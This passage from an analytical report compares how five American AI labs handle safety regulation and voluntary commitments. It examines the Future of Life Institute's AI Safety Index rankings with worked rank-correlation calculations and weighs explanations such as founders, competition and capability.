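Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also building a body of their own to set standards and test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, published in July 2026, and news of the talks emerged in September. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund and which polices their conduct. The labs hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

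The lack of oversight is a serious weakness. A federal agency supervises the financial body that Hassabis wants to copy, and Google's own policy proposal includes government supervision. Without that supervision, the labs could ignore a bad test result or withdraw. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

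Meta and Musk are holding back for different reasons, according to *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), which draws partly on the Financial Times. Zuckerberg thinks competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to make AI safe. He does not object to independent evaluation, but he does not want the whole industry to follow the same rules and pace. Meta also worries that approval before release would favour large companies with closed models.

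Musk supports slower development and said "Dario is right" about it, but he distrusts a system in which the biggest labs lead the rule-making. His concern is reasonable, since the three founders are xAI's main competitors. His own plan would also benefit xAI, because mutual testing would give it an early look at their models.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has likewise warned that large AI companies could use safety to win rules that favour them. The founders have been spending more on federal lobbying. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times as much. But Meta and xAI signed the White House accord in late September, under which each lab hires its own external auditor. The two companies seem to object less to outside inspection than to a common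 authority that their competitors helped design.

### Principle and self-interest

| Lab | Pentagon's terms | European code | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Review before release, 2026 | Joint standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused two uses | Signed in full | Leaned in favour after amendments | Endorsed | Agency with power to block; weaker in leaked bill | Founder |
| OpenAI | Accepted, with stated red lines | Signed in full | Opposed | Lobbied against, then asked for more | Federal testing and evaluators inside labs | Founder |
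| Google | Accepted, reportedly without a veto | Signed in full, with complaints | Opposed | Left much of the argument to trade groups | Self-certification | Founder |
| Meta | Not one of the four contractors | Refused | Opposed | Welcomed after signing; funded groups against strict state rules | Opposed | Holding back |
| xAI | Accepted | Safety chapter only | Musk in favour | No prominent position | Labs test one another | Holding back |

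Meta has been the most consistent, resisting nearly every binding rule that would limit what it releases, from SB 1047 to the joint standards body. This fits both Zuckerberg's stated belief in spreading AI widely and the interests of a company that publishes model weights, so it's impossible to tell from Meta's answers which matters more.

Anthropic has usually supported outside rules, though less forcefully in private drafts and negotiations than in its essays. Most of these rules also suit it, since it already does much of what they require. The Pentagon dispute is more informative because accepting the Pentagon's demand would have served Anthropic's commercial interest. In the cases covered here, no other lab gave up as much to keep a limit.

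xAI's answers look erratic, but they fit Musk's long-standing worry about catastrophic AI and his dislike of rules on data or rules led by competitors. Google has mostly accepted what the other large labs accepted, while preferring forms of oversight that leave the decision to release with the company. The Future of Life Institute judged, on evidence up to June 2026, that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

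OpenAI has changed position the most since then. Its new support for regulation came after a serious accident, while California was investigating it and it was preparing to sell shares, so it had strong reasons to look responsible. California's next bill should be a harder test of that support, because Newsom's recommendations include a power to shut down dangerous models immediately, and the state might use that power against OpenAI first.

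## Whether the ranking of the labs holds over time

The labs responded differently to the Pentagon, Europe and California, but each response was a single decision. A ranking repeated every few months is a better test of whether such differences last. The Future of Life Institute has graded all five labs four times since December 2024. Anthropic came first of the five every time, and Meta and xAI always took the last two places. These grades are limited evidence of a lasting order, because much the same people gave them each time, mostly on the basis of what the labs chose to publish. A different index, which measures openness, put Meta ahead of Anthropic in 2023 but behind it in 2025.

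### How the AI Safety Index is made

The institute's staff first collect evidence on each company, including system cards, safety frameworks, news reports and results on public tests of safety. They also send each company a survey, which had 35 questions in the latest edition. They sort the evidence by indicator, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

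A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in each domain. Not every expert grades every domain, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4 for an A down to 0 for an F, with a plus or minus changing the number by about 0.3. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

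In Summer 2026 Anthropic got C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+ in the six domains. Those letters average 2.55:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66, because each letter covers a range of averages.

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed. Small gaps between companies could easily depend on one or two experts' grades. If four experts grade a domain and one of them raises a grade by a full letter, the company's overall score rises by 0.04 (1 ÷ 4 ÷ 6). In December 2025, xAI led Meta by only 0.07.

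The institute's president, Max Tegmark, has called for legally binding safety standards, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One panel member, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, a group that OpenAI subpoenaed during the fight over SB 53. These views and ties could influence the grades, although OpenAI has still come second in the last three editions.

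### The five labs in four editions

The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the three indexes that followed it. The rankings include only the five American labs.

| Lab | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (1st) | 2.64 (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (3rd) | 2.10 (2nd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
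| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (2nd) | 1.76 (3rd) | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | 0.65 (5th) | 1.06 (5th) | 1.10 (5th) | 1.32 (4th) |
| xAI | 0.75 (4th) | 1.23 (4th) | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (5th) |

The July 2026 edition was still the latest in early December. Its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so it does not account for the Hugging Face breach, the delay to Astra, Anthropic's pauses or xAI's rewrite of its framework at the end of June.

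Labs have changed places twice. OpenAI overtook Google in July 2025, as Hardin (2025) announced for the Future of Life Institute in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. The institute credited OpenAI with publishing its whistleblowing policy and testing models before adding safeguards, among other things. A year later, Meta overtook xAI.

The ranking doesn't show how far apart the labs are. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.81 in the first edition to 0.38 in the fourth, while the gap between the first and last of the five labs grew from 1.48 to 2.01.

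All five labs scored higher in July 2025 than in December 2024, by an average of 0.48. Some of that rise may come from a redesign, in which the institute cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and changed part of the panel. But the score of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, fell by 0.49, so the new version did not simply raise every score.

### Working out the rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It is based on the sum of the squared differences between each lab's places in the two rankings.

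| Lab | Place in December 2025 | Place in July 2026 | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 2. With *n* labs, the coefficient is 1 minus six times that sum, divided by *n*(*n*² - 1):

1 - (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 1 - 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9

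Five labs can be ranked in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). One of these repeats the earlier ranking exactly and scores 1. Four others swap a single pair of neighbours and score 0.9. A random order would therefore score at least 0.9 in 5 cases out of 120, or about 4% of the time.

A comparison of the first edition with the fourth includes both swaps. The squared differences in rank then add up to 4, which gives a coefficient of 0.8. Eight of the 120 possible orders, or about 7%, give a coefficient at least that high. Statisticians often treat a result as notable if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. With only five labs, a single extra swap is enough to push the result above that 5% threshold.

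### Why 0.9 overstates the stability

The 4% figure compares the real ranking with a random shuffle, but nobody expects the labs to change places at random every seven months. Much of the evidence carries over from one edition to the next. Anthropic's corporate structure, for example, counts in its favour each time.

Six of the seven experts who graded the labs in July 2026 had also served on the December 2025 panel, and four have served on all four panels: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. The Future of Life Institute also kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two. Keeping the method steady helps track change, but a panel that judges one lab too kindly will probably do so again.

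#### How much disclosure counts

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones. A lab that publishes a lot gives the panel more to reward. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the first edition after it dropped its general pause commitment. Reviewers sharply criticised that decision but also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed.

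Survey participation may have helped Meta overtake xAI. xAI answered the survey for the December 2025 edition but not for the July 2026 edition, and Meta did the reverse. In information sharing, the domain that counts survey participation directly, xAI fell from C to D and Meta rose from D- to D+.

If neither grade in that domain had changed, xAI would have scored about 0.82 overall and Meta about 1.22, so Meta would still have been ahead. The survey also asks about whistleblowing policies, which belong to the governance domain, where xAI fell from D to F. Restoring the earlier grades in both domains would cut Meta's lead from 0.67 to about 0.2. These figures are rough because the exact domain scores are unpublished, but they suggest silence explains a good part of the gap between the two labs, though probably not all of it.

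#### What a larger group of companies adds

Eight companies appeared in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. Among them xAI fell three places, from fourth to seventh. The squared differences add up to 18, so the coefficient drops to 0.79:

1 - (6 × 18) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.79

That is still fairly high. But the 0.9 figure covers only the American labs, so xAI's fall looks like a swap with one neighbour, when Chinese companies also passed it.

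### xAI below two Chinese companies

| Company | Country | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

A company's country does not determine its score. The four highest-scoring companies are American, but xAI, which is also American, scores below two of the three Chinese companies. In December 2025, xAI scored slightly above all three.

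xAI did better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in risk assessment and safety frameworks. Neither Chinese company has published a framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI lost its advantage in current harms, where it got an F and they each got a C-. Reviewers cited Grok's sexualised images, including those of children. Three of the nine companies failed overall, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

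### Rankings made in other ways

If the ranking is real, people who use other methods should find a similar one. Three groups of researchers have compared at least four of the five labs.

#### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Companies got points only for actions they had publicly documented.

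| Lab | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% |

xAI did not sign the commitments, so it has no score. Only one indicator separates each of the top three labs from the next. The two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, an average of seven per company, before the whole team settled them. The order of the top three is therefore weak evidence.

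Meta's last place is a little firmer, because it doesn't depend on the three indicators for protecting model weights. Meta met none of those, which may seem unfair to a company that published its best models, but it also met the lowest share of the remaining indicators among the four labs, 20 of 27.

The AI Safety Index, published that same month, ranked OpenAI third, behind Google. The two rankings of these four labs have a correlation of only 0.4. One reason is that the panel judged the quality of a lab's safety work, while Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company's other actions worked against them. OpenAI had also declined to support the institute's first edition of the index, which lowered OpenAI's transparency grade.

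#### SaferAI's scoring of frameworks

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, judged only the text of the safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

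| Lab | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |

Stelling and colleagues' ranking differs from the AI Safety Index mainly on Meta, which they scored one point above Google. They explain that Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google's uses more discretionary wording. Google does better when graders also count its safety research and system cards.

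xAI's results show the weakness of judging only the text. It scored 21% for analysing risks, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, probably helped by its two numerical limits for release, one of which its coding model soon exceeded.

The scores are also out of date. They apply to version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which still had the general pause commitment, and to xAI's framework before the company removed the numerical limits.

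#### The transparency index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) is meant to measure how much companies reveal about their AI models. Each edition has 100 indicators, only some of which concern safety testing. They cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
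| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |

The order of the first four labs reversed completely between 2023 and 2025 (a rank correlation of -1). This is the best evidence against a fixed ranking, although changes in the method account for some of the reversal. In 2023 the researchers relied on information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which could contain new information, and scores rose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that they rewrote the indicators for 2025.

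Meta's fall probably reflects a real change as well. About a third of the indicators concerned data, labour and computing power in both 2023 and 2025, so the index still covered the subjects on which developers of open models did well. The fall also fits Meta's thinner documentation of Llama 4.

Anthropic's five-point lead over Google in 2025 is more impressive than it looks. Companies that submitted reports generally scored considerably higher, and Google, OpenAI and Meta all did so. Anthropic did not, so the researchers gathered its information themselves. Wan and colleagues also found that Anthropic disclosed enough on nearly every indicator where OpenAI did, and on others where OpenAI did not. Klyman, one of the paper's lead researchers, took a job at Google that October, after the team had finalized the scores.

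A lab can do well on safety policy and poorly on transparency. When Anthropic was still the only company with a published scaling policy, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave it 82% for how well its policies met British government guidance. At about the same time, Anthropic ranked last of these four labs on transparency.

#### Where the rankings agree

| Ranking | Labs from first to last | Correlation with the July 2026 AI Safety Index |
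|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | -0.8 |
| White House commitments, evidence to 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | 0.8 |
| SaferAI, frameworks of 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI | 0.9 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI | 0.9 |

In the three more recent rankings, Anthropic is first or second, and xAI is last wherever it appears. The order of the labs between them depends on the method. The coefficient of 0.8 means little by itself, because a random ordering of four labs would produce one at least that high one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orders).

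The rankings are also not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, and the first edition of its index used the transparency index as evidence. Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index. All of these rankings depend heavily on what companies publish, so their agreement can't show how much of a high score comes from disclosure.

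The labs can be compared without relying on graders by how quickly they made disclosures after the fault at Irregular. Meta was weeks faster than Google, which is consistent with SaferAI's scoring.

### The case for stable traits

If the differences are stable traits, something lasting about each lab must produce them. The argument has four premises.

#### The same labs stay on top

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been the top three in all four editions of the AI Safety Index. Cumming wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (December 2025) that the top performers were widening their lead. The gap between third and fourth place had grown from 0.53 to 0.91 in five months.

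One could object that 19 months is a short time and that the same experts gave many of the grades. The transparency index covers a longer period and shows a reversal. The gap after third place has since narrowed to 0.69 because Meta improved. So the record supports sorting the labs into two groups better than ranking them in a fixed order from first to fifth.

#### Founders and owners shape what a lab does

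Anthropic's founders wanted to make safety more central, and Zuckerberg and Musk control their companies. Because a lab's founders and voting rights change slowly, its conduct is likely to change slowly too.

Meta doesn't fit this premise well. Its score doubled between December 2024 and July 2026 while Zuckerberg remained in control, and he stopped releasing the weights of Meta's leading models and then resumed. xAI's score also rose and fell under Musk. Musk has warned about catastrophic AI for much longer than Zuckerberg has, but his lab now scores lower. A founder's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to their lab's conduct. The founder's real priorities may be a better guide, but outsiders mostly infer those from the lab's conduct, which the premise is supposed to explain.

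The index is an imperfect measure of safety conduct because its governance domain includes company structure. A lab with an outside trust gets credit for it whether or not the trust makes the lab's models safer. However, leaving out the governance grades does not change the order of the five labs in July 2026.

#### Safety-minded people gather at certain labs

Jan Leike and John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. If the people who care most about safety join the lab with the best reputation for it, that lab should become more careful and the others less so.

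OpenAI's score rose from 1.32 to 2.28 after the departures of 2024, and Anthropic's lead over it shrank. Some of the rise came from OpenAI taking part in the survey and from the redesign of the index. Even so, the scores don't suggest that the departures made OpenAI fall further behind. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, so the scores might not reflect the full effect of the departures.

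#### Labs respond differently to the same pressure

Only Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and only Meta rejected the whole European code. Wan and colleagues found similarly wide differences in transparency, with scores ranging from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney. They concluded that a company's score mostly reflects how much it prioritizes transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures.

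Another possible explanation is who the labs sell to. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were consistently more open than those selling to consumers. A bank that buys an AI system may insist on documents that someone using a free chatbot never asks for. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, so some of its apparent character may be behavior that helps it sell. That doesn't explain why it refused the Pentagon's terms, since refusing put its business with contractors at risk.

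### The case for passing episodes

On the opposite view, the labs are similar companies in different circumstances. When the circumstances change, the ranking should change with them.

#### Competition pushes every lab the same way

Four of the five labs have weakened their pause promises. Reviewers for the first edition of the AI Safety Index said that without independent oversight, companies could not resist cutting corners for profit. Reviewers for the fourth edition warned that labs' exceptions for when competitors are careless encourage a race to the bottom.

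Pressure on all the labs can explain why their promises got weaker, but not why one lab stays ahead of another. The top three labs' scores barely changed between December 2025 and July 2026, although it was clear by July that the four labs had retreated from their promises.

A more careful version of the premise is that competition leads labs that are behind to skimp on safety, while labs that are ahead can accept delays. xAI's late reports fit this. Meta fits it less well, because its score rose in 2026 while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

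#### Laws make the labs more alike

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute blamed the widening gap between companies partly on the lack of common rules. Since then SB 53 has come into force, the European duties have begun to apply, and the labs' frameworks have grown more alike. If law removes the differences between the labs, those differences were not deeply rooted in the companies themselves.

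The gap between the scores of the first and last of the five labs widened from 1.57 in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, to 2.01 in July 2026. SB 53 sets no minimum safeguards, and the European Commission gained its power to fine companies only in August 2026, after the latest scores. SB 53 had not narrowed the gap in its first five months, but stricter law might still do so.

#### Labs with stronger models do more safety work

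Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have generally had the most capable models, and they are also the top three for safety. This may be because dangerous models need testing and safeguards, so labs with weaker models can reasonably do less. If so, Meta and xAI should become more careful as their models improve. Meta revised its framework a day before it launched Muse Spark, which gives this some support.

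The panel's first edition provides some evidence that differences in staff size and model capability don't explain the ranking. The Future of Life Institute considered adding a third of a point for companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, and found that this would not have changed the order. Weak capability also can't explain why xAI published its report on Grok 4 six weeks late, since that model was strong in biology. IBM, whose models are not at the frontier, has the highest score in the transparency index's history.

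#### Single products and decisions cause the big changes

xAI's fall in July 2026 followed the surge of sexualised images from one tool and a survey that it did not return. Either could be a one-off. If xAI answered the next survey and had no new scandal, its score might recover quickly.

The images explain only part of xAI's fall. xAI already had an F for current harms in December 2025, before the surge, so that grade could not get worse. Its grades fell in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. xAI's reports were also late two years in a row, which is hard to explain by a single accident.

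### Founders weighed against the other explanations

Competition best explains what the labs have in common. It pushed four of them to loosen their promises to pause, regardless of who owned the labs. It is much worse at explaining why some labs rank above others, and so is the law, which applies to all five.

Capability and ownership vary between labs, so they are the more serious rival explanations. Capability fits the division between the top three labs and the other two, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic scores well above Google, which has strong models and far more money. The aims of Anthropic's founders better explain that gap, as well as the company's refusal to change its terms for the Pentagon. Meta's commercial position explains its conduct better than ownership does, because its policy on model weights changed under the same owner.

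xAI is harder to judge. Musk's control, weaker safety staffing and the pressure to catch up all point in the same direction, and outsiders have never seen one without the others. No founder or controlling shareholder has handed over any of the five labs since the index began. Until one does, a ranking can show that a lab's conduct has persisted under its present leaders, but not whether those leaders are the cause.
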